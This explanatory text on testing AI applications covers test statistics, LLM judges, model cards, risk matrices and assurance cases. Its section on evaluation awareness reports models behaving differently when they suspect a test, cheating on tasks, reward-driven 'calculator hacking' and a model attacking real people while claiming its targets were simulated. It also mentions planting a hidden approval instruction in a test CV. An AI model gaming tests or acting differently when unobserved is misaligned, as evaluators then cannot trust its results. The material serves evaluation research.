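| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Does the application resist attacks typed by a user, and attacks hidden in material it reads? | Filters and standing instructions |

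The team first identifies the risks that matter for its product and sets thresholds, then runs the tests, and finally compares the results with the thresholds and decides what to fix. In the first step, CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from bills and invoices, decided that its main risk was a wrong figure and its second was someone manipulating the system into reporting zero emissions.

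Output testing checks what the application produces without looking inside it. Component testing examines the parts, either one at a time or by switching one off to see what changes. IMDA recommends component tests even when the outputs look good, because an application may give the right answer even after fetching irrelevant documents. An application that refused every request would leak nothing but would be useless, so there are also checks for excessive refusal.

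IMDA leaves some of the hardest work to the organisation. It rejects a universal passing mark because a medical tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry service, so each organisation sets its own. Two products with very different failure rates can therefore both meet the Starter Kit's baseline. IMDA also recommends no ready-made benchmark for bias or data leakage, because both depend too much on how the product is used. The employer with the applicant screener would have to write those tests itself. It could submit the same CV several times with only the name changed, and include a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the applicant.

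### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the employer sends the screener 300 test CVs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run of *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 300 tests, the bound is about 1%. A screener that fails on one in every hundred CVs would still pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. At that rate, it would fail on about 1,000 of an employer's 100,000 applications. The true rate may be far lower, but passing the tests is not grounds for assuming so.

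| Tests with no failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this still allows in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more for higher risks. People can feasibly review sets of that size, which will expose common faults but can't establish that a serious fault is rare. IMDA acknowledges this difficulty but understates it, saying that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. That level of confidence requires about 92,000 prompts. With 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate is 63%.

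A good product can also fail a small test. An employer that wants to show a failure rate below 1% with 300 tests can't allow any failures, since one failure raises the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6%. A screener with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass all 300 tests only 22% of the time.

The calculation depends on two assumptions that test sets often break. The first is that the tests are independent. If an engineer writes 30 CVs and has a language model reword each one ten times, the 300 resulting files may cover only 30 different situations. In the worst case, where all ten versions of a CV always succeed or fail together, the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Running the same prompt repeatedly is still worthwhile because it measures how much a language model's answers vary, but it adds no new situations.

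The test cases must also be a fair sample of the inputs the bound covers. A clean run on well-formatted English CVs supports a claim only about similar CVs. If a team repairs its application until every test case passes, the final clean run shows mainly that the repairs worked on those cases. The team needs new cases to estimate the failure rate.

### When another model does the marking

People can't read every output of a large test, so many teams have a language model judge the outputs. The judge misses some failures and wrongly flags some good outputs. Suppose the application truly fails 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of good outputs.

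reported rate = (true rate × catch rate) + ((1 − true rate) × false alarm rate)

= (0.02 × 0.90) + (0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067

The reported failure rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. In 1,000 outputs the judge flags 67, of which only 18 are real failures. Most flags are false because good outputs outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on good outputs produces many flags. The same judge would flag about 15 of 300 flawless outputs.

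Someone who knows the judge's two rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

= (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

To estimate the two rates, people mark a sample of outputs themselves and compare their marks with the judge's. The correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. The corrected figure is 0.8% if that rate is really 6%, and 3.1% if it is 4%. Estimating the false alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 outputs that people have marked as good. The test result also varies by chance. Even if both of the judge's rates were known exactly, a test of 300 outputs would leave a 95% interval from zero to about 5% around the corrected 2%.

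Judges can also miss failures, which makes a system look better than it is. A judge that catches half of all failures and raises no false alarms would report a failure rate of 1% when the true rate is 2%. If that judge found no failures in 300 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. When UK AISI used an automated monitor to count models' attempts to cheat in its tests, it checked the monitor against examples people had found, but still presented the counts as lower bounds.

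IMDA warns that judging models may favour longer answers, give different verdicts on different runs, and share the weakness under test. For example, a judge that interprets veiled insults poorly will not catch them reliably. IMDA wants human experts to check a sample and always stay involved. It also describes how Moonshot pairs test sets with judges. For AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful content, the developers picked a model that misses fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives they considered. This choice is sensible for safety, but a team that uses a different judge can get a very different result, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of scorers showed.

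A grade of A from Moonshot therefore needs to come with the number of prompts, the name of the judge and the judge's measured errors. AI Verify Foundation reports that testers in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a Singapore trial of outside testing, similarly wanted standards under which two testers of the same system would reach the same outcome.

### Test prompts and real use

Even a large test with a perfect judge can mislead if the prompts differ from what users type. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, lists three weaknesses of the usual pre-release tests: they cover too few uses, they over-represent prompts chosen to cause trouble, and models can often recognise them. Difficult prompts are good for finding out how a system fails under pressure, but their failure rate is not an estimate of the failure rate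 in ordinary conversations.

One way to test a new model before release is to replay real conversations. Researchers took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to see how well the test had predicted the new model's behaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

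Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts did so in 7 of the 13, which is about chance. For GPT-5.4, the only model for which the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcome, replay also estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did. But overall it was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates hardly changed, and for those the assumption was already close. Replay is mainly useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which a developer can't know in advance.

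In one forecast, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, 21 times as high. Training rewards this behaviour even though it isn't what the developers wanted. Even at the higher rate, a normal test set would usually miss it, because a run of 300 prompts would show no cases nine times out of ten.

Few people can use this method fully, because it works best with private conversations, which OpenAI acknowledges outside evaluators generally can't access. The company being evaluated therefore often holds the most informative evidence. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of chats instead, and the forecasts were weaker but still informative. Their own data also excludes business customers, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the model directly, so it is least useful for judging products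 like the applicant screener.

### Testing the model without the application

The 21-fold error also shows why a test of the model can miss a fault in the product. The researchers took conversations from GPT-5.4's own release and had GPT-5.4 answer them again inside the test set-up. The model and the conversations now matched real use, and only the surroundings differed, such as the behaviour of the tools the model could call. The largest errors remained, so in the worst cases the system around the model mattered more than the choice of conversations. Without the differences in surroundings, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

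An engineer who builds on a bought model changes those surroundings greatly. The supplier's safety results come from testing the model with the supplier's own instructions and tools, or with none. IMDA treats these results as useful evidence of how likely a risk is, but adds that further training on a company's own data can weaken a model's safeguards. In the screener, the code that extracts text from CVs might drop the second column of a two-column layout. The model would then reject qualified people after receiving only half of their CVs, yet it would still pass every test run on the model alone.

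Conversely, a model with a weak score on harmful content may be safe inside an application that filters inputs and outputs. The supplier's tests are still useful in both cases because they are easy to consult and help engineers choose between models.

### Models that notice they are being tested

Engineers who rely on a behavioural test assume that the system would act the same way outside it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) casts doubt on this for the most capable models. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models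 within a few months.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to measure how often this awareness changes what a model does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic's published account contains little information on whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't adjust the other results for the effect of awareness.

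Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they recognise a test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which researchers suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the author added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days on one task, very tentative.

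OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction, with models doing worse in tests than in comparable real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must respond safely. All six models studied showed this gap. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Stating the correct purpose and stating a wrong one moved results strongly in opposite directions.

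These findings can be reconciled. The line added to the Fable task also revealed the task's purpose, since it mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour. What a model thinks a test is about may matter more than whether it suspects a test. A model that guesses correctly can behave better than it normally would, and one that guesses wrong may, for instance, treat a safety warning as a puzzle to get around. If so, a test score can make a model look better or worse than it should, and no fixed adjustment will correct it.

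A failed test is hard to dismiss, but good behaviour by a model that recognised the test leaves open what it would do elsewhere. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in settings where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appeared to believe that nothing was real.

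Anthropic's published guidance for Claude permits the model to point out a suspected test but asks it to behave the same whether or not it is being tested. If training achieved this, it would not matter whether the model recognised a test, but checking that requires comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour when it does not think it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice the test.

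OpenAI has put more of its effort into making tests resemble real use. In the replayed conversations of Williams and colleagues, models showed signs of awareness that they were being tested about as often as in real traffic, and far less often than in conventional tests. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and turned the observed failures into new tests. It reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This approach is more useful to ordinary engineers because they can copy it. The employer with the screener, for example, has last year's applications, which are real and so give the model little reason to suspect a test. If the employer has permission to use them and handles names and addresses carefully, it can run them through a new version of the whole screening software, compare the decisions with the old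 ones, and have people read the cases where they differ.

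## What do documents, questionnaires and risk scores add to testing?

An employer whose applicant screener handles 300 test CVs correctly has learned something about the screener's failure rate. The employer may still not know where the label "qualified" came from, which jobs the screener was never meant for, or who has to act if the selection ratio drops. Teams record this information in documents and questionnaires, and many also score each risk so they can deal with the biggest first.

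### Model cards and datasheets

A model card is a short document that developers publish with a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* because systematic errors in commercial systems, such as face recognition that worked badly for darker-skinned women, had been discovered only after the systems were in use. They proposed a card of one or two pages with nine sections. The entries below are invented for the screener.

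| Section | Entry for the applicant screener |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2.1, March 2026, with an address for questions |
| Intended use | First sift for warehouse jobs; not for promotions |
| Factors | Sex, ethnic group, age, layout of the CV |
| Metrics | Selection ratio and true positive rate |
| Evaluation data | 600 applications from one month |
| Training data | Five years of applications, labelled by whether recruiters offered an interview |
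| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and each combination of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Past recruiters may have underrated group B |
| Caveats and recommendations | Nobody has tested CVs in languages other than English |

Mitchell and colleagues particularly emphasize combinations of groups. They cite a 1976 lawsuit in which judges reasoned that General Motors could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men.

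A screener can have the same fault. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the screener selects 30 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. The selection rate is 40% for men, for women, for white applicants and for Black applicants, so an engineer who tests sex and ethnic group separately will find no disparity. But the rate is 30% for Black women and 50% for white women, a ratio of 0.6.

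Datasheets do a similar job for data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its test results and recommended uses. Its questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. One question asks whether the creators observed the data directly, got it from people's own reports or inferred it from something else. For the screener, an honest answer would show that "qualified" means "interviewed by our old recruiters", which no test that uses the label could show.

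Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read the datasheet questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They say the questions are not a checklist, and worded them to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also warn that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains.

### How completely people fill them in

Most counts of model cards come from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, where cards have become more common. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that 43% of models there had a card in October 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% had one by August 2025, though half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words.

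Developers write about training much more often than about limitations. In the 2022 data, 74% of cards had something on training, 17% on limitations and 15% on evaluation. The newest large count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), shows a similar pattern. It used an automatic extractor on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, and found a licence for 73% of them, a named dataset for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%.

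The same extractor found no statement of intended use for any model, which can't be right. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 popular cards had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of 100 cards. Several other fields in the large count are also exactly zero, so the extractor is probably at fault, and its low figures for limitations and safety may be underestimates too.

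But checking by hand can also reveal large gaps in documentation. For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four people checked 39 items on the cards of 500 sentiment models, which label text as positive, negative or neutral. They found nothing on bias, risks and limitations for 96% of the models and nothing on out-of-scope use for 99%. For 23%, they could not tell which output stood for which sentiment. These were the most downloaded models of their type, but the top 100 accounted for nearly all of the downloads, so most of the sample was hardly used. Engineers will usually find some account of a well-known model's limits, but often not for an obscure variant.

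Kadasi and colleagues also report that 88% of developers overstated their models' performance, but this goes further than their evidence. Few cards identified the test data, so the researchers ran the models on other datasets and compared the scores with the published ones. Models normally do worse on unfamiliar data, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the developer exaggerated. The result does show that a score on a card is a poor guide to performance on other data.

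Dataset documentation has similar gaps. *CroissantMiner* (2026) finds that 602 papers introducing datasets documented an average of 19.2 of 30 standard fields. Over 90% described the dataset's uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter explained what was missing from the data or when the creators had collected it. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) finds that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face had cards with every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

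Engineers who buy access to a large commercial model depend on what its developer chooses to disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of those developers, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index added new indicators and companies that year, which may explain some of the fall. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens once people use their models.

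Liang and colleagues tested whether model cards affect downloads. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each, and the team compared these models' downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models, but the cards had no clear effect on the other 26, perhaps because the weeks after the change included the Thanksgiving holiday. Even a consistent rise would show only that cards attract users. Nobody measured whether readers saw a model's limitations and chose another model, as Mitchell and colleagues hoped they would. A full card also does not indicate a good model. In the sentiment study, the completeness of a card correlated fairly strongly with downloads (0.62) but only weakly with accuracy (0.23 at most).

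### Question banks

Model cards and datasheets describe one model or one dataset, while a question bank is a larger collection of questions about the whole project, including who runs it and what happens when it fails. *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, presents 293 questions drawn from five risk frameworks and sorted by Australia's AI ethics principles. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version with three levels of questions and a risk register, which lists known risks and what the team is doing about each. Users of the online version, CSIRO's *Question Bank for Safe and Responsible AI Risk Assessment*, can filter the questions by lifecycle phase, so a team about to release a product can skip those about whether to build it.

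The question sets are long. CSIRO (2026) has a separate bank of 253 questions on inclusion alone, which would take about 21 hours at five minutes a question. One remedy is to match the number of questions to the risk. In the British Home Office's question set, published as CDDO's *AI Assurance Questionnaire v4.3*, 47 of the 146 questions apply to every system, 95 only to high-risk systems and 4 only to generative AI. Governments have written other self-assessments, including the UK's AI Management Essentials and the tool explained in the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). Kim and colleagues' maturity matrix gives comparable questions to outside assessors.

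A good question can prompt an engineer to run an unplanned test, or reveal that nobody is responsible for switching the system off. But the answers usually come from the team that built the system. The published evidence for CSIRO's question bank is also weak, because its case study comes from the researchers who created it.

### The UK's AI Risk Management Toolkit

Britain's Government Digital Service published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* in September 2026 for government teams that build, buy or run AI. It combines guidance, a list of more than 100 questions, a workbook and a dashboard, and it follows the Orange Book, the government's general manual on risk.

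GDS wants a team with varied expertise to do the work, ideally under a named AI governance officer. Senior leaders decide how much risk is tolerable. Data teams, AI engineers, security staff and lawyers each cover their own field. The system's users and experts in the department's business contribute their knowledge of the setting. In a small team, one person may hold several roles.

The team starts by looking for risks in nine categories. The questions here are shortened.

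| Category | One of the questions |
|---|---|
| Financial | What will it cost to scale up after the pilot? |
| Legal and regulatory compliance | Could the way the supplier trained the model break data protection law? |
| Transparency and explainability | Do the people affected need an explanation of a particular output? |
| Fairness | Could any variable be a proxy for a protected characteristic? |
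| Accountability and governance | Who is ultimately accountable for the system and its outputs? |
| Contestability and redress | How can someone whom the system has wronged seek redress? |
| Technical robustness | What is the plan if a supplier's data or software fails? |
| Security | Are there new ways to attack the organisation? |
| People and the environment | Could the system harm anyone's physical or mental well-being? |

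A team that asked the fairness question early might have removed the home address from the applicant screener before training the model. Other questions are about testing itself, such as how the team has tested for bias. GDS doesn't prescribe a metric or a limit for this, so the department has to choose between equal selection rates and equal opportunity.

The team enters each risk in the workbook with its scores and planned treatment, or uses an existing risk register that also tracks owners. The dashboard shows the overall risk profile and the chances of different degrees of success and failure. The team then compares each risk with the department's "risk appetite", which is rated on a five-level scale from averse to eager, and chooses among four kinds of treatment.

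- **Avoidance** removes the exposure, for example by not using the screener.
- **Limitation** keeps the risk within an acceptable range, for example by having recruiters check rejections.
- **Transference** moves some of the liability to someone else, for example through an indemnity from the supplier.
- **Acceptance** means recording a tolerable risk and doing nothing more.

Most treatments GDS suggests are forms of limitation, and many begin with "establish policies", so an engineer still has to write the policy. It classifies telling users that they rely on the outputs at their own risk as transference. That may shift the blame to a recruiter, but it doesn't reduce the number of mistakes the screener makes.

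### Multiplying likelihood by impact

The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, and multiplies the two. Departments may adapt the scales, which look like this for financial losses:

| Score | Likelihood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million |
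| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million |

The next table applies them to three risks. The risks and sums are invented for illustration, but the impact levels come from GDS. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the sum.

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants win compensation | 4% | £10 million | 1 × 5 = 5 | £400,000 |
| The department has to repeat a recruitment round | 25% | £10,000 | 3 × 2 = 6 | £2,500 |
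| Staff have to correct records by hand | 90% | £5,000 | 5 × 1 = 5 | £4,500 |

The repeated recruitment round ranks first, although the compensation claim has an expected loss 160 times larger. The claim ties with some clerical work.

Multiplying the scores is misleading because they are only ranks. A loss that scores 5 is over 100 times as large as one that scores 1, but the multiplication treats it as five times as large. The top band also has no upper limit, so losses of £2 million and £200 million score the same. A risk with a likelihood under 5% can't score more than 5 in total, however severe it is. If the chance of the compensation claim rose from 4.9% to 5.1%, its total score would double.

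GDS lets departments weight the categories by importance. This would not help here, because all three risks are financial and a weight would multiply their scores by the same amount.

The likelihood scale also lacks a time period. Suppose the screener wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000 because of an unusual CV layout, and 10,000 people apply in a year. The chance for any one application is 0.1%, which scores 1. The chance of at least one such rejection during the year is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%, which scores 5. With an impact of 3, the same fault scores either 3 or 15, depending on which event the team had in mind. The score is meaningful only if the team has written down the event and the period.

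Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such faults are common to risk matrices, the grids of likelihood and impact on which these scores are based. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices do worst when frequent risks are mild and rare ones are severe, and can then rank risks less accurately than chance. Many AI products have this mixture of frequent small errors and occasional disasters. Cox also pointed out that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings, because categorizing an uncertain outcome requires judgment.

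Defenders of risk scores usually argue that the score is the least important part of the exercise. A lawyer, an engineer and a manager have to discuss what could go wrong before they can agree on a score, and the register then records who is responsible for each risk. For a new AI system, there may be no data to calculate an expected loss, and some harms, such as a loss of public trust, have no obvious price. GDS lists such harms separately and advises teams to consult experts about them.

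This is a good reason to hold the meeting and keep the register, but a team can do both without multiplying scores. If it can estimate the probability and amount of each loss, it can rank risks by expected loss and consider separately any loss too large to survive. If it can't, it can write down why it judges one risk to be worse than another, so that readers can at least see the reasons. A product such as 6 looks like a measurement, and a busy manager may well sort the workbook by that column.

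### Do checklists change what teams do?

There is little direct evidence of what documents, questionnaires and risk scores add to testing. Madaio and colleagues (2020) developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. Their work suggested that a checklist could turn improvised habits into a regular process and support individuals who were already raising concerns, though much would depend on the organisation's culture. They did not compare teams that used the checklist with teams that didn't.

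*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools, including six for documentation and five workshop guides or playbooks. Most of the evaluations tested whether people could use a tool, often in small studies under laboratory conditions. Few tested whether it changed how anyone developed AI. Berman and colleagues explain that evidence of a datasheet's effectiveness would be something like a measured fall in misuse of the data after a company adopted the datasheet. The download experiment by Liang and colleagues is closer to a trial than most of this work, but it measured popularity.

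The common worry is that people will treat documentation as a formality and carry on as before, and some of it already looks like a formality. Only 2% of the cards in the 2022 data had a section on environmental impact, and 85% of those sections were template text inserted by model-building software. In the 2026 count, nearly every model had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. The extractor may have added some of the placeholders. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that many dataset creators give only a superficial account of how people labelled their data, and that a datasheet provides no way to score a dataset's quality. A creator can therefore answer every question on a datasheet truthfully even if the dataset is bad.

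Automatic completion sharpens the disagreement about purpose. Gebru and colleagues opposed it because they wanted creators to think while they wrote. A program that finds a dataset's licence or collection dates in a paper helps readers who need only those facts, provided it leaves a field empty when the paper has no answer. More than a quarter of the fields in the hand-checked part of *CroissantMiner*'s collection should be empty. But a team that has a language model fill in its risk questionnaire gets a complete form without the discussion, which is the best reason to use a questionnaire. A manager could check whether the discussion took place by asking the team what it changed as a result.

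## How is the evidence joined into an argument that a system is acceptable?

An employer can have test results, a model card and a risk register for its applicant screener and still not know whether to use it. Someone has to state what each item supports and whether together they are enough. An assurance case does this through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

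Safety cases come from industries where one accident can kill many people. In 1988 explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit safety cases to the regulator, and British regulations of 1992 required them to. In a safety case, an operator has to explain why its own platform is safe enough, rather than only show that it followed a rulebook, and the regulator can reject the explanation.

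An assurance case starts with a top claim, such as "this screener is acceptable for the first sift of warehouse applicants". The context fixes what the claim covers: the version, the jobs, the applicants and what recruiters do with the output. The people writing the case then break the top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test result, a document or a record to support it. They also write down doubts and what they did about them. The breakdown is usually the hardest step to get right, because every sub-claim can be true while the top claim is false. If nobody wrote a sub-claim about applicants with disabilities, good evidence for all the others won't reveal the omission.

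### Two ways to draw a case

Most authors draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, rectangles hold claims (called goals), parallelograms hold the strategy for splitting a claim, and circles point to evidence. Separate symbols hold context, assumptions and justifications. A diamond under a claim means the claim is not yet developed.

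Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), associated with the British consultancy Adelard, uses fewer symbols and places more emphasis on the step between levels. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes arguments as bridging rules that connect sub-claims or evidence to the claim above, and side claims as extra reasons to trust those rules. For the screener, a side claim might be that last month's applicants resemble next year's.

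A diagram can be correctly formed in either notation even if its content is false. For example, an author can draw a rectangle reading "the screener is fair" above a circle reading "test report" when the report shows that the screener is unfair.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a detailed method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Its six stages run alongside development. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a ready-made GSN argument with its own evidence.

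In the first stage, the team sets the scope by deciding which of the whole system's safety requirements the component must meet. In a self-driving car, for example, the component might have to locate pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. If another part of the car provides a backup, the component may need to do less. The component's case assumes that the system's requirements are right, and the case for the whole car has to justify that assumption.

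In the second stage, the team turns this into requirements for the model. "Locate pedestrians" might become a rule that the box the software draws around each person is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Other sample requirements are 93% accuracy in detecting whether anyone is present, and detection whatever the person's pose. Generic accuracy is not enough, because misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30. Domain experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them, to check that meeting them would make the car safe. The employer also turned a word, fairness, into a number, but AMLAS requires a written justification for doing so.

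The third stage covers data, which the team checks for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Completeness soon becomes impossible, as in an example from Hawkins and colleagues where 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. The team has to show which are missing and argue that the gaps don't matter. As an example of imbalance, Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male. The team also sets aside verification data, chosen to make the model fail in realistic ways, and hides it from the developers so that they can't tune the model to it.

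In the fourth stage, developers train candidate models, record the reasons for their main choices, and test the candidates on data not used in training. If a model fails more often on images taken in bright sunlight, the team may go back to the third stage and collect more of them. In the fifth stage, the team tests the chosen model against each safety requirement, using the hidden data. In the sixth, the team integrates the model into the system and tests them together, because some requirements, such as response time, depend on the hardware as well as the model.

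The method produces a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 items of safety evidence in the AMLAS process. The method suits a screener that the employer trained itself, because Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn once from labelled examples. An engineer who builds a screener on a bought language model can do the first two stages and the last two, but the supplier holds most of the evidence for the third and fourth.

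### From safety to fairness

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, applies the same form to other goals, such as fairness and explainability. Its Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform is a free, open-source web tool for building such cases. The user writes a goal claim, adds context and a strategy, breaks the goal into "property claims" about the system or the project, and links each one to evidence. Others can then read and comment on the case. Burr and Leslie (2022) explain the reasoning behind this approach in *Ethical assurance*.

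Safety arguments are hard to transfer to fairness because people don't agree on what counts as a fairness failure. People who disagree about how safe a car should be still agree that hitting a pedestrian is a failure. But an author who reduces the claim "the screener is fair" to equal selection rates has already chosen one disputed definition of fairness. The platform lets the author defend that choice and lets other people challenge it.

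### A small case for the screener

The table sets out an invented case for the employer's screener. The top claim is that the screener is acceptable for the first sift of warehouse applicants. The employer has decided that this claim requires all four sub-claims to hold.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software reads CVs correctly | 300 varied test CVs with no failures | Do real CVs have stranger layouts? | Supported for similar CVs, up to a failure rate of about 1% |
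| It selects group B at no less than four-fifths of group A's rate | One month's applications, with a ratio of 0.75 | The interval runs from 0.59 to 0.96 | Unsupported |
| Qualified people have the same chance in both groups | True positive rates of 75% in each | "Qualified" may mean "liked by past recruiters" | Unsupported until someone checks the label |
| Rejected applicants can get a human review | A written procedure and records of trial requests | Do applicants know about it? | Supported if the rejection letter tells them |

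The argument fails at the second sub-claim. An assurance case requires the employer to support the claim that the screener meets the limit, and data consistent with ratios of both 0.6 and 0.9 don't support it. By contrast, a test report could easily describe an interval that includes the limit as "no significant breach found", which a busy manager would read as a pass.

Four more selections from group B would have satisfied the four-fifths rule for that month. Putting the whole interval above 0.8 would have taken 19 more, which would have raised group B's selection rate almost to group A's.

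The employer can collect more data, change the screener and test it again, or change the claim. If recruiters read every rejected application, the screener only sorts the applications, and the employer can argue that an unequal ratio does less harm. But it then needs evidence that recruiters sometimes overrule the screener, because people tend to follow automated advice. The employer can't honestly leave the top claim unchanged and move the 0.75 to an appendix.

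### Authors who look for good news

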